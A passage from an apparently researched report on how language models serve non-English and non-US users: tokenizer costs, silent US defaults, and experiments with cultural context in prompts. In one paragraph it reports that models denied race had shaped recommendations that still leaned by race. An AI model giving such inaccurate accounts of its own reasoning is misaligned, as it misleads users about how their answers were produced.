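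In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) tried to control for the amount of training text in each language, using the number of Wikipedia articles as a rough proxy. Chiu measured 24 tokenizers on 15 languages and had benchmark scores for seven of the models in 11 of the languages, 77 in all. The analysis also controlled for each model's size and general ability.

The best predictor was the share of words that the tokenizer keeps whole. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with a score 5.7 points higher, or 4.3 points after the adjustment for Wikipedia. Fertility, the measure in both African studies, was a much weaker predictor. Its link with the scores was marginal (p = 0.065) and weakened with the Wikipedia adjustment (p = 0.14), though it became significant when Chiu instead adjusted for the share of the vocabulary in each language's script.

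These results provide little evidence about the token premium itself. Chiu splits text into words at spaces, so a "word" of Japanese can be a whole phrase that takes 37 tokens or more. The study's cost measure compares tokens per character, which puts Chinese at 2.1 times English on DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer, but Câmara found that Chinese took fewer tokens than English for the same content. The 77 scores also come from only 11 languages, each scored on seven models, so the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest.

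Chiu's comparison within the Qwen2.5 family controls for more, because the five model sizes share a tokenizer and a mix of training data. A tenfold increase in size raised the English score by 34.9 points and the Hindi score by 25.8. Across the 11 languages, those with more whole-word tokens gained more from size (a rank correlation of 0.91, or 0.78 after the Wikipedia adjustment). The comparison rules out differences between model families but not the main confounder, since any shortage of Hindi text in the training data would affect all five models.

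For English alone, Chiu found no tokenizer measure that predicted benchmark scores across 22 models. Fertility ranged only from 1.42 to 1.67, so a relationship with scores would have been hard to detect.

### Changing only the tokenizer

To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers have to train the same model twice on the same data, with two different tokenizers. They must also choose whether "the same data" means the same number of tokens or the same text. Matching the number of tokens is closer to how companies budget their training, but the model with the less efficient tokenizer is then trained on less text. Matching the text better isolates the effect of splitting it into more tokens, but training with the less efficient tokenizer then takes more computation.

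Regmi and colleagues got better predictions when they stopped splitting Nepali words at the vowel signs, which is good evidence that severe fragmentation is itself harmful, at least in small models. The hybrid tokenizers of Foroutan and colleagues changed token counts far less and had no clear effect on accuracy.

In the largest such experiment, *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with 46 tokenizer configurations. The main analysis compares 29 of these within each of 31 languages. For example, it tests whether a model does better in Tamil when its tokenizer splits Tamil into fewer tokens, which avoids comparing Tamil with a language like German that differs in much more than fertility. When fertility was one standard deviation higher, prediction error was 0.018 bits per byte higher, or about 1.5%. Meister also tested whether the models gave a higher probability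 to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one in 24 languages, but the link between fertility and performance on this test was not significant.

The relationship reversed when Meister scored 215 languages, 184 of which were absent from training, and higher tokenizer fertility was associated with better predictions. Meister's explanation is that a vocabulary built for a few languages splits an unfamiliar one into bytes, and the model's guesses about those bytes are cautious. A broader vocabulary splits it into longer pieces that resemble words in languages the model was trained on, which leads to confident mistakes. If that is right, efficient tokens don't help a language much unless the model also trains on text in it.

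For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with popular tokenizers, on English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, which came to 100 GB of text with the byte-level tokenizer and 477 GB with the one that compressed text most. They then asked the models simple questions and measured how much accuracy fell when native speakers introduced typing errors, missing accents and other realistic changes.

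Neither fertility nor the token premium explained which models had the smallest drops. TokenMonster had the smallest average drop, 17%, even though its 32,000-entry vocabulary was learned from English alone and it needs more than nine times as many tokens for Farsi as for English. The other 13 tokenizers had drops of 22% to 27%. However, TokenMonster's model did somewhat worse on the unaltered questions, and models with larger vocabularies tended to score higher on standard tests. A tokenizer can therefore use many tokens for a language and still handle its misspellings well.

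In an older experiment that Meister cites, Rust and colleagues (2021) found a clearer benefit. Replacing a multilingual tokenizer with one built for a single language improved results on nearly all tasks and languages. The tokenizer mattered about as much as the language's share of the training data. The models tested were of an earlier kind, trained to fill in missing words rather than to write answers.

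None of these experiments shows how much a high premium harms the answers of a current chatbot. Researchers use small models because training is expensive, but small models can't do the relevant tasks. On a multilingual reading test, Meister's models did no better than guessing, and Altıntaş and colleagues' models did only slightly better. To find out, someone would have to train a much larger model twice and test both versions on questions they can answer in many languages.

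### How far the gap has narrowed

DeepSeek came close to the opposite experiment when it kept the tokenizer of its V3 model for R1, an improved model that reasons before it answers. In tests by Lundin and colleagues, V3 averaged 54.0% in the African languages and R1 averaged 67.1%, while their English scores differed by less than two points. R1's gap with English was a third smaller, although each question took the same number of tokens in both models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had an even smaller gap of 15 points.

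Part of R1's advantage may come from the test's instructions, which told models to give only the final letter. V3 had to answer immediately, while R1 could reason first. Reasoning adds output tokens, so speakers of these languages may get better answers by paying for more tokens. Reasoning didn't help equally in every subject. R1's gap with English was 12 points in elementary mathematics and 36 in microeconomics.

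These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have continued to narrow the gap between languages, at least in translation. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark published in August, compares models by release date. Average translation scores for languages with little online text rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. For well-resourced languages, the average rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because it had little room to rise. The gap is therefore much smaller for users of the best models than the averages suggest, though it is still clear.

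*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), which has models translate text into other languages and back, also reports a sharp drop for languages with little online text. Its comparisons suggest that reasoning helps most in those languages, but not with every model. The non-reasoning version of Google's Gemma 4 31B matched or beat the reasoning version overall, and its advantage was clearest in those same languages. Speakers who pay for the extra reasoning tokens therefore may not get a better translation.

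## Tests of what models assume when the user says nothing

Users who write in English avoid the extra token costs but can still get an answer meant for another country. Researchers measure how often this happens with underspecified prompts, which ask a question whose right answer depends on where the user lives or who the user is, but leave that detail out. They then record whom the answer fits. If someone asks in Spanish for the emergency phone number, a reply of 911 fits a user in Mexico or the United States but not one in Spain, where the number is 112.

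A test like this measures a model's assumptions rather than its errors. The reply "911" is right for one user and dangerous for another, and the researchers deliberately don't specify which user is asking.

### Whose law the answer describes

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested four models from US developers and three from Chinese developers on 60 short prompts about law and public services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination." They ran each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese under three conditions: no added instruction, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer.

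A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 responses without knowing which model had produced them and noted whose institutions each one described. An answer about the IRS, the US tax agency, counted as American. An answer that compared US and Chinese tax brackets counted as covering several countries, and a remark that most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates counted as general. A second annotator relabelled 150 responses and agreed with the first on 83%.

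The table shows the percentage of each kind of response, pooled across the seven models. The instruction to be helpful changed the shares for the US and China only slightly, so the table omits it.

| Prompt | US | China | Another country | Several countries | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no instruction | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| Chinese, no instruction | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| English, one answer only | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
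| Chinese, one answer only | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

Without instructions, models assumed US law in only about a quarter of their English answers, and nearly half of the answers compared several countries. The 75% rate applies only when a model has to choose one country. For real questions, the rate probably falls between these two figures. A noun phrase like "unemployment insurance and its coverage" invites an encyclopedia-style answer, while a person who asks when their tax return is due wants one date.

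Chinese prompts more often got an answer based on one country's law. About half of the responses described China's law, even when nothing pushed the model to choose a country. Inferring the country from the language spares people who live there from naming it, but it works against people who have moved abroad. A Chinese speaker in California who asks about unemployment insurance is far more likely to get China's rules than California's.

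The language of the prompt mattered more than the developer's country. When prompted in English with no instruction, the Chinese models described US law twice as often as Chinese law (16% against 8%). Across all three conditions, GPT-5.4 described US law in 25% of its English answers, compared with 54% for Gemini 3 Flash. The audit can't show whether these habits come from the training text, alignment training or instructions the companies add.

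Wang and Suresh didn't test users, so their figures don't show how many people act on the wrong country's rules. They do cite a report that, in the 2026 tax season, Canadian accountants were correcting AI advice that applied US tax rules to their clients.

### American answers in other languages

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) uses simple facts because laws are hard to compare across dozens of countries. The researchers wrote 44 questions with a definite answer in each place, such as the drinking age or the first president, and had them translated into 12 languages. Annotators supplied the answers for 49 countries and regions. The researchers then asked 32 models the questions with no added context.

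Some US answers are also right elsewhere. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too, so a model that gives 21 to an Indonesian speaker may simply be correct. The team therefore subtracted the matches that coincidence would produce:

US bias = share of responses containing the US answer − share of local answers that happen to match it.

Across the 11 languages other than English, responses contained the US answer 50% of the time. Coincidence accounts for 26 percentage points of that, leaving a bias of 24 points. The bias was near zero for Falcon 3, an open model, and 42 points for xAI's Grok 4. It was much larger on questions about government and infrastructure than on questions about leisure and culture.

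The 50% figure sounds worse than it is, because it includes responses that also gave the right local answer. The team sorted the American answers by what they did to the local one:

| What the response did | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added a US answer to a correct local one | 17.5% | A question in Korean about the phone code gets the codes of Korea, the US and Japan |
| Chose the local option that matches the US | 8.7% | A question in Spanish about the emergency number gets only 911 |
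| Replaced the local answer | 6.5% | A question in French about the constitution gets 17 September 1787, the date of the US one |
| Used the US as a point of comparison | 1.4% | A question in Spanish about verb forms gets a comparison with English |

The Korean reader loses a second to an unwanted American phone code, but the French reader gets a false answer and may have to ask again or look it up. About one response in 15 gave this kind of false answer.

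In *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) paired 1,936 requests with invented users, each with a particular country, religion, age group, health condition, field of work or preferred style. In one condition, four models saw only the request, such as one for reliable mobile carriers, and another model judged whether the answer suited the invented user. Answers suited the user's health condition 74% of the time and the age group 66%, but the religion only 25% and the country 10%. Stating the country raised the country score to 99.7%.

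A model that isn't told the user's country can't score well on this test, and its score depends on which countries the team assigned to the users. The 10% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often real people get answers for the wrong country. The difference between subjects is more useful. Cautious health advice suits nearly everyone, but no list of mobile carriers is right for both Kenya and Canada. When the country was missing, most answers were US-centred or Western, and few acknowledged that the request was ambiguous.

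### When an American answer is fair

A model that gives an answer specific to the United States does its user less harm if it says so than if it doesn't name the country. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, included this distinction in the rubric they used to score answers to 3,077 real questions. People had asked chatbots these questions, all in English, about health, money, law and other subjects where bad information can do damage.

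The scorer first checks whether the question points to a country. Medicare or a W-2 tax form points to the United States, and the NHS points to Britain. If the question doesn't point to a country, the answer fails when it presents American agencies, laws or dollar amounts as though they applied everywhere. It passes if it prominently labels the information as American, tells the user to check local rules, or contains only universal content, as in most of biology.

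Under this rubric, "Your savings are insured up to $250,000" fails, while "In the United States, savings are insured up to $250,000, and other countries have their own limits" passes. A model can answer for the United States and still pass, as long as the answer makes that choice explicit.

Without web search, GPT-5.4 failed on 3% to 5% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 10% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on about 14%. Search raised the failure rate for two of the three models. Claude's doubled to about 21%, perhaps because English-language searches return so many American pages. Many of the questions have the same answer everywhere, such as which foods are high in protein, so the failure rates on questions that depend on the country must be higher.

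These results are also rough. Two of the researchers, who had helped write the rubric, scored a sample of answers by hand. Their agreement on the improper-default criterion was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Discussion raised it to 0.40, while agreement over all the criteria reached 0.79.

### Users who have to state their race

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, ran the same kind of test on race in the United States. They generated about 120,000 requests for seven chatbots. In half, a school-leaver with certain grades and test scores asked for five universities. In the other half, someone moving to New York, Los Angeles or Chicago with a certain budget asked for five neighbourhoods.

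Some requests gave no sign of race. Others contained features of a dialect, or mentioned a sport, club, job or hobby that people associate with one group. The most direct requests ended with a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black." The team used official statistics to calculate what share of each recommended place's population was of the user's race.

The table averages the published results for the models. (The neighbourhood columns leave out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose published figures there repeat its university figures.)

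| User | Universities, race unstated | Universities, race stated | Neighbourhoods, race unstated | Neighbourhoods, race stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | 81% | 45% | 46% |
| Black | 9% | 28% | 10% | 37% |
| Hispanic | 10% | 32% | 30% | 47% |
| Asian | 4% | 9% | 12% | 19% |

White users got nearly the same places whether or not they mentioned their race, but for Black users the share roughly tripled when they did. In this report's terms, White users were the default users, and everyone else had to add context to get advice that took their background into account. That context is only one short sentence, but the user has to be willing to tell a technology company their race.

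It is harder to say whether the answers without that sentence were worse. The measure treats a place as fitting when many people of the user's race are there, but not every Black student wants a historically Black college. Stating race could also narrow the advice a great deal. When Black users stated their race, the neighbourhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended were home to 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, compared with over half for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The study is good evidence that the default answer resembles the one for White users, but weaker evidence that it serves other users badly.

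All seven models are from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and the team collected the data in February 2025. The percentages therefore describe models that newer ones have since replaced.

### Recognising the user and answering for someone else

Real conversations usually contain hints about where the user is. Someone who has just mentioned buying a thermometer at Fnac, a French chain, is probably in France, and a model could use that hint without being told the country. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, June 2026) tested whether models do this.

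One test used conversations written for users from ten countries, with hints such as shop names and phone number formats. Each conversation ended with a picture and a question, such as what temperature a thermometer showed. Answers were scored only on the unit, so Celsius was right for a French user and Fahrenheit for an American. In a separate run, the models had to name the user's country.

With one hint, the models named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly as hints were added, even though the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user. Telling them to work out the user's country before answering closed most of the gap between the two, and nearly all of it for the strongest models, but it added output tokens. The models tested were fairly small or cheap, and the gap was narrower in the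 larger ones, so it may be smaller still in the best current systems.

Okite and colleagues found a similar weakness over longer periods. When models were given the user's side of 50 earlier conversations, one or a few of which revealed the relevant trait, the share of suitable answers rose only from 43–47% to 49–57%. Even when given just the revealing conversation, the models missed the trait in 20–30% of cases. A user who mentioned last month that they live in Kenya can't count on a model to use that information when they ask about phone contracts.

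Miao and colleagues also asked their questions without any hints. When the models had to name a country, most answers were "unknown", and the most common guess was the United States. The same models gave prices in dollars but tended to use metric units, which Americans seldom use. The default user in this test therefore uses Celsius and dollars, a combination that fits few real people.

### Is the default a reasonable guess?

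The objection to silent defaults is that the model doesn't state its assumption, so it would hold even if every answer needed one. Some answers do, such as a tax deadline, since no date is right everywhere. But a model can state its assumption, as the *WILDSEEK* rubric requires, or avoid making one, as models did in over 70% of the English answers when Wang and Suresh gave them no instructions.

The most common user is arguably the best guess. If a model has to pick one country and every mistake is equally bad, picking the country with the most users minimises the number of mistakes. By this standard, 911 is a sensible answer to a question in Spanish, because Mexico has more Spanish speakers than any other country.

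The standard doesn't justify most of what Mor-Lan and colleagues found, though. Few people who ask about the constitution in French mean the American one. Within each language, models favored countries with more speakers, but population explained only 41% of the variation, and a tenfold larger population raised a country's score only slightly. Spain and France scored high, while Honduras, Bolivia, Haiti and Mali scored low. In English, models gave answers for Australia, New Zealand and South Africa less often than they should have.

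Even when a model correctly guesses who its most common user is, its mistakes always fall on the same people, which a count of mistakes doesn't show. If the model assumes users are American, a New Zealander gets the wrong country's rules on tax, employment and tenancy, while an American never does. Recent immigrants are even worse off, because they may not know the local rules well enough to notice the mistake.

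The most serious argument against better guessing is that it turns into stereotyping. In the study by Kantharuban and colleagues, mentioning a hobby or job that people associate with Black Americans raised the Black share of the neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended from 12% to 20%, though the user hadn't asked for that and anyone can have the hobby. Users couldn't find out by asking, because every model's recommendations to users who weren't White still leaned towards the user's race when the model denied that race had played a part.

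In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on posts by people in distress, where a wrong assumption can hurt more. They added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant", to the posts and compared the replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B blamed the distress on a minority identity in up to 9% of replies, although the posts gave no reason to. For majority identities, such as White or straight, they did so in at most 0.5% of replies. The rate was highest for immigrants, at 34% for Gemini on one set of posts. In one pair of replies, the writer's "financial worries" became "your immigration status".

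Those users had stated their identity explicitly. A model that guesses identity from hints would make the same unsupported assumptions and would sometimes get the identity wrong too. But the problem is avoidable, because Phi-4-mini rarely made such assumptions, and more detailed instructions, written with a clinician, brought the average rate across all six models below 1%.

The strength of this argument depends on what the model is guessing. Everyone in France uses Celsius, so a model that infers France and answers in Celsius isn't stereotyping, and if it guesses wrong, the user spends a few seconds converting. By contrast, race doesn't determine where a person wants to live or why they are unhappy. Tax and employment law are in between. The country determines the rules, but a single hint such as the user's language can suggest the wrong country, and the mistake can be expensive.

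### What a clarifying question costs

A model could ask "Which country do you live in?" instead of guessing. Wang and Suresh recommend this for questions about law and public services when the user hasn't named a place. They acknowledge that frequent questions are tiresome and may most burden newcomers who don't yet know the terms they need, but they didn't measure this burden.

Let *q* be the share of users outside the default, *c* the cost to one of them of a wrong answer, and *a* the cost of reading and answering the question. Asking costs every user *a*, while guessing costs the average user *q* × *c*. Asking is therefore cheaper overall when

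*q* × *c* > *a*.

Suppose a user takes eight seconds to read the question and type "Canada". If a wrong answer wastes a minute, because the user notices it at once and asks again, the question saves time on average when more than 13% of users are outside the default. If a wrong answer wastes an hour, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. A guess is usually better for the unit on a thermometer, but a question is almost always better for a tax deadline or the notice period in an employment contract.

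Counting tokens gives a similar result. If a clarifying question takes 20 output tokens and a wasted answer takes 300, asking the question saves output tokens overall when more than about one user in 15 would otherwise have to ask again.

These sums give everyone's time equal weight. Asking also spreads the burden more evenly, so someone who thinks the current distribution is unfair could favor asking even where it takes slightly more time in total.

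Other methods provide much of the benefit with less effort. A model can answer for the most likely country and name that country in its first sentence, which takes default users a second or two to read and tells everyone else what to correct. When the answers are short, as with emergency numbers, it can give them for two or three countries. A product can also ask for the user's country once and pass it to the model with every request, which is more reliable than having the model look for it in old conversations. Users would need to be able to override that setting, since people travel and emigrants often have questions about the country they left.

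None of this transfers easily to race or religion. Asking every user for their race before recommending a university would be intrusive, and most requests don't need it. A model can ask what the user is looking for, such as a particular community, a low price or a short commute, and let them decide whether to say who they are. Goel and colleagues similarly suggest that when someone is in distress and the role of their identity is unclear, a model can invite them to explain it.

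## Experiments on adding cultural context to the prompt

If the model doesn't ask where a user lives, the user has to say so. Researchers call this cultural prompting: telling the model in the prompt which country or culture the answer should suit. To measure how much it helps, they run the same task with and without the cultural information and compare the scores:

gain = score with context − score without context.

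A user who improves their score by adding cultural context to the prompt has caught up with the default user only if that score reaches what the default user gets without the added context.

### Distances on a map of values

Most of this work follows *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024), which used the Inglehart–Welzel map. Social scientists use this map to place countries by how people answer ten survey questions on topics such as happiness, trust and the importance of God. One axis runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

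Five of OpenAI's GPT models answered the same questions, first as "an average human being" and then as one born and living in a named country. The team did this for 107 countries and territories. Each set of answers gives a point on the map, and the misfit is its straight-line distance from the country's own point:

*d* = √((*x*<sub>model</sub> − *x*<sub>country</sub>)² + (*y*<sub>model</sub> − *y*<sub>country</sub>)²).

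When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming the country reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the countries' own from 2.42 to 1.57. It brought the answers closer for 71% of countries with GPT-4o and 81% with GPT-4-turbo.

Results varied widely by country, which the averages don't show. When the prompt named the country, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Its answers already matched Finland's almost exactly without the prompt, so naming Finland could hardly bring them closer but could move them much further away. That doesn't explain the result for Taiwan, where the distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

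*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Country prompts worked best for places such as India, China and Kenya, whose survey answers differ from those of English-speaking countries in several ways at once. They helped little for Britain, Canada and the United States. Models may therefore capture the broad contrasts between countries but not the finer ones. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that models understated the differences between societies even when the prompt named the society. Asking in the local language reduced this understatement by 22% to 69%.

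### What six words buy

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested language models on everyday situations rather than surveys, which people seldom ask a chatbot to fill in. They took social norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to national customs, and used a language model to turn them into 9,261 short scenarios. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the model being tested is asked what the host should do. According to the Atlas, a host in Indonesia puts the present aside to open later.

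Three models answered in their own words, given different amounts of context. A sentence such as "This interaction takes place in Indonesia" gave the country, and another, such as "Gifts are not opened immediately upon receiving," gave the norm. Two other models judged whether each answer matched the norm, and human annotators agreed with each judge about 86% of the time. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched.

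| Context in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and a false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

When the prompt gave no cultural context, the models' answers fitted Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States better than the other 70 countries, by 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points. Naming the country in the prompt cut this gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. The models' internal states changed least when the prompt named the United States, which suggests that they had been answering roughly as if the prompt already named it.

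The smaller lead compares two groups that both name their country, but an American doesn't need to. The published averages and gaps are enough to work out, approximately, how the other 70 countries do against English-speaking users who add nothing:

| Countries | Country stated | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five English-speaking | No | 64% | 65% | 74% |
| Other 70 | No | 42% | 38% | 50% |
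| Other 70 | Yes | 58% | 63% | 74% |

With six words of cultural context added to the prompt, Qwen, the largest of the three models, answers as well for other countries as it does for English-speaking countries without them. Gemma comes close with the same addition, while Llama still has a gap of about six points. All three models are fairly small and all the prompts were in English, so the amount of added context needed may differ for the best current systems or for other languages.

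Stating the norm as well gives much better answers, but a user who can state it has less reason to ask. Models are also less likely to accept a norm stated by a user outside the default. When a correct norm from one of the other 70 countries differed from the answer the model would have given without it, the models followed the norm only 61% to 67% of the time. Naming the country as well raised this to between 88% and 92%.

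A user who states a cultural norm incorrectly gets worse answers than one who doesn't mention it. Llama and Gemma mostly repeated the mistake as fact, even when they had answered correctly given only the country. Blocking the false sentence inside these two models usually restored the right answer, so the information was still there. Accuracy also depended on the wording. In a smaller sample, 15% to 48% of answers were right when the prompt stated the false norm plainly, 43% to 91% when the user then expressed doubt about it, and at most 8% when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs. Someone who has just moved to a country may therefore get better answers by saying when they aren't sure of a custom.

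### Choosing an answer and writing one

Arif and colleagues also gave the models each scenario as a choice between two answers. Without context, the models picked the right one 70% to 78% of the time, though only 40% to 52% of their open answers were right. Guessing between two answers would score 50%. The options also supply much of the answer, because a model shown "set the gift aside to open later" only has to recognise the custom, not come up with it.

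When the prompt named the country and the models chose correctly, their open answers to the same scenario matched the norm only 65% to 81% of the time. Some of the other answers weren't wrong but left the custom out or mentioned it as one possibility. The judges didn't count these as matches, so stricter scoring of the open answers accounts for part of the difference.

The test format can hide the burden entirely. With two options and no context, Gemma did 1.4 points worse on the English-speaking countries than on the others, but with open answers it did 26.3 points better. The open answers are a better guide to what people will get when they ask for advice, because most of them don't supply the right answer as one of two options.

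### Where naming the country didn't help

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models with the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's questionnaire, which scores countries on six dimensions, including individualism and deference to authority. For each country, they added up the differences between its scores and those of all eight models. Naming the country in the prompt reduced this total for the United States, India, Japan and China, but raised it from 1,129 to 1,169 for Iran and from 1,310 to 1,489 for France.

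The Iranian total combines opposite results. Mistral Large moved closer to Iran, from 206 to 104, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 moved further away, from 68 to 136 and from 131 to 198. Five of the eight models moved away from France. When answering as French people, all eight gave answers closer to the American scores than to the French ones.

These distances partly depend on constants that Luther and Brown added to center each dimension at 50. A different constant would shift all the models' scores by the same amount, so a move that now counts as away from France could count as towards it. The results are a good reason not to assume that naming a country helps, but they are weaker evidence about how well models know France.

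Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, found that a persona prompt had almost no effect on models' preference for Western items over local ones. The models completed sentences such as one about a typical Korean dessert drink, and the team measured how often a Western item like espresso scored higher than a local one like *sikhye*, a sweet rice drink. Across ten language settings, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the Western item in 36.4% of comparisons. Telling the model that it had the relevant cultural background changed this to 36.2%, and asking it to think about how that culture differs from Western ones gave 36.9%. Qwen3-8B's rate also hardly changed.

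This Llama is a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so it isn't surprising that it didn't follow them. Qwen3-8B was trained to follow instructions, but the test sentences already made the culture clear, so the persona added little information. In sentences with no cultural cue, the persona did reduce the preference for Western items, from 43.4% to 40.5% on Llama and from 45.8% to 43.3% on Qwen. Lee and colleagues count this as a fault because they want the model to stay neutral in those sentences. For a Korean user who has just stated their background, it would be a small improvement.

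Extra training worked far better, reducing Llama's figure from 36.4% to 15.2% without lengthening the prompt. But it requires access to the model's weights, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) also found no benefit from naming the country. It tested 14 cases on five models, with one sample of each combination, so it could easily have missed a benefit.

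### From two words to a paragraph

Some tasks may need more cultural context than a country's name. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate five emails from an American employee to a Japanese supervisor, including an apology and a request for more time. The shortest prompt was only an instruction to translate. A longer one described the sender and the reader and included a request for a polite tone that suited Japanese norms. The longest also included etiquette rules, such as using the supervisor's family name and job title and opening with a set phrase.

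Fifty native speakers of Japanese rated every translation on scales from 1 to 7:

| Prompt | Words | Appropriate tone | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate only | 7 | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Describes the reader | about 100 | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Adds the etiquette | about 270 | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Describing the reader improved the rating for tone by 0.20 points, and adding the etiquette brought the improvement to 0.31. The extra 0.11 could be due to chance, but only the longest prompt made readers significantly more willing to do what the email asked. The plain translations already scored well, so there was little room for improvement.

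The user here is American, so default users also have to add context when they write for someone from another culture. They probably have to add more for less documented cultures. Tenzer and colleagues expect short prompts to work mainly for cultures that the training text covers well, such as Japan's.

Nearly all the words in these prompts are common enough to be single tokens, so counting words and punctuation marks gives a rough token count. (Lee and colleagues' own counts of 24 and 39 "words" seem to include the punctuation.)

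| Study | Added context | Tokens added, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Luther and Brown | "from France" | 2 |
| Tao and colleagues | "born in Thailand and living in Thailand" | 7 |
| Arif and colleagues | "This interaction takes place in Indonesia." | 7 |
| Lee and colleagues | Persona | 24 |
| Lee and colleagues | Persona and comparison with the West | 39 |
| Tenzer and colleagues | Description of the reader | 110 |
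| Tenzer and colleagues | Description and etiquette | 350 |

Even 350 tokens cost only about 0.3 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's input price. The effort is a bigger burden. At 40 words a minute, naming the country takes about nine seconds and typing the longest prompt takes almost seven minutes. A user who doesn't already know Japanese email etiquette would also need time to learn it.

### Letting software find the wording

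Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, automated the writing with DSPy, a software framework that treats a prompt as something to optimize:

1. One model, the proposer, writes several candidate instructions.
2. The model that needs the instruction answers the ten survey questions under each of them, for many countries.
3. The software measures the average distance from the real survey results and keeps the instruction with the shortest.
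4. The team tests that instruction on countries the software hasn't used.

The table compares the results with those of a simple handwritten prompt, "You are a citizen of" followed by the country. The optimized row uses the better of two search methods and a large proposer. Lower values are better.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
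| No country | 2.22 | 2.82 | 3.09 | 2.79 | 3.15 |
| Handwritten | 0.97 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| Optimized | 1.35 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.36 |

Optimization beat the handwritten prompt on four of the five models, by a wide margin on Llama 4. With a tiny proposer, it was clearly better only on Llama 4. Eren and colleagues don't print the winning instructions, so readers can't tell how many tokens those instructions add.

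Someone who wants advice about a birthday present can't use this method, because it needs survey data, a capable proposer and many test runs. A company could do the work once for all its users. The instructions also worked on countries left out of the search, so the company might use them for countries with no survey. But it would be optimizing for agreement with surveys, which may not be what its users want.

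### Typing the context once

A user who keeps repeating the same facts can save them instead. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) explains that ChatGPT applies its custom instructions to every conversation, so users don't have to restate their situation. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as products that also keep a memory between conversations.

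Saved context still reaches the model as text. *Towards a unified user modeling language for engineering human centered AI systems* (2025) describes a system that automatically adds the user's saved profile to the prompt, along with an instruction to adapt to it. The user types the profile once, but the model processes it again with every request. *Attn-GS* (2026) warns that including a long profile in full makes answers too slow and expensive.

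A short profile costs little. A 20-token note about country and employment adds 20,000 tokens over a thousand requests, or 16 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's price before any caching discount. The 350 tokens of Japanese etiquette would add $2.80 over the same number of requests. Saving the text removes nearly all of the repeated typing, but the same tokens are still sent with every request.

Users still have to know that the setting exists and what the model gets wrong without it. Automatic memory seems less dependable than a written instruction. In Okite and colleagues' tests, models often failed to use a trait revealed in an earlier conversation. According to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, OpenAI's help pages also don't explain how ChatGPT chooses what to draw from past chats.

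Saved facts can also appear in answers where they aren't relevant. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one sample instruction that tells the model not to force unrelated memories into an answer and another that tells it to always look for a connection. Under the second, a user in Kenya might get Kenyan examples in an answer about algebra. A single saved profile also doesn't cover someone who writes to people in Japan and Brazil on the same day.

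### Does a national average fit a person?

Tao and colleagues count a prompt as a success if it moves the model's answers towards a country's average, but that doesn't always make the answers better for someone who lives there. Suppose a survey asks how justifiable divorce is, on a scale from 1 to 10, and half the population answers 1 and the other half 9. A model that answers 5 would match the country's average exactly, even though nobody there gave that answer.

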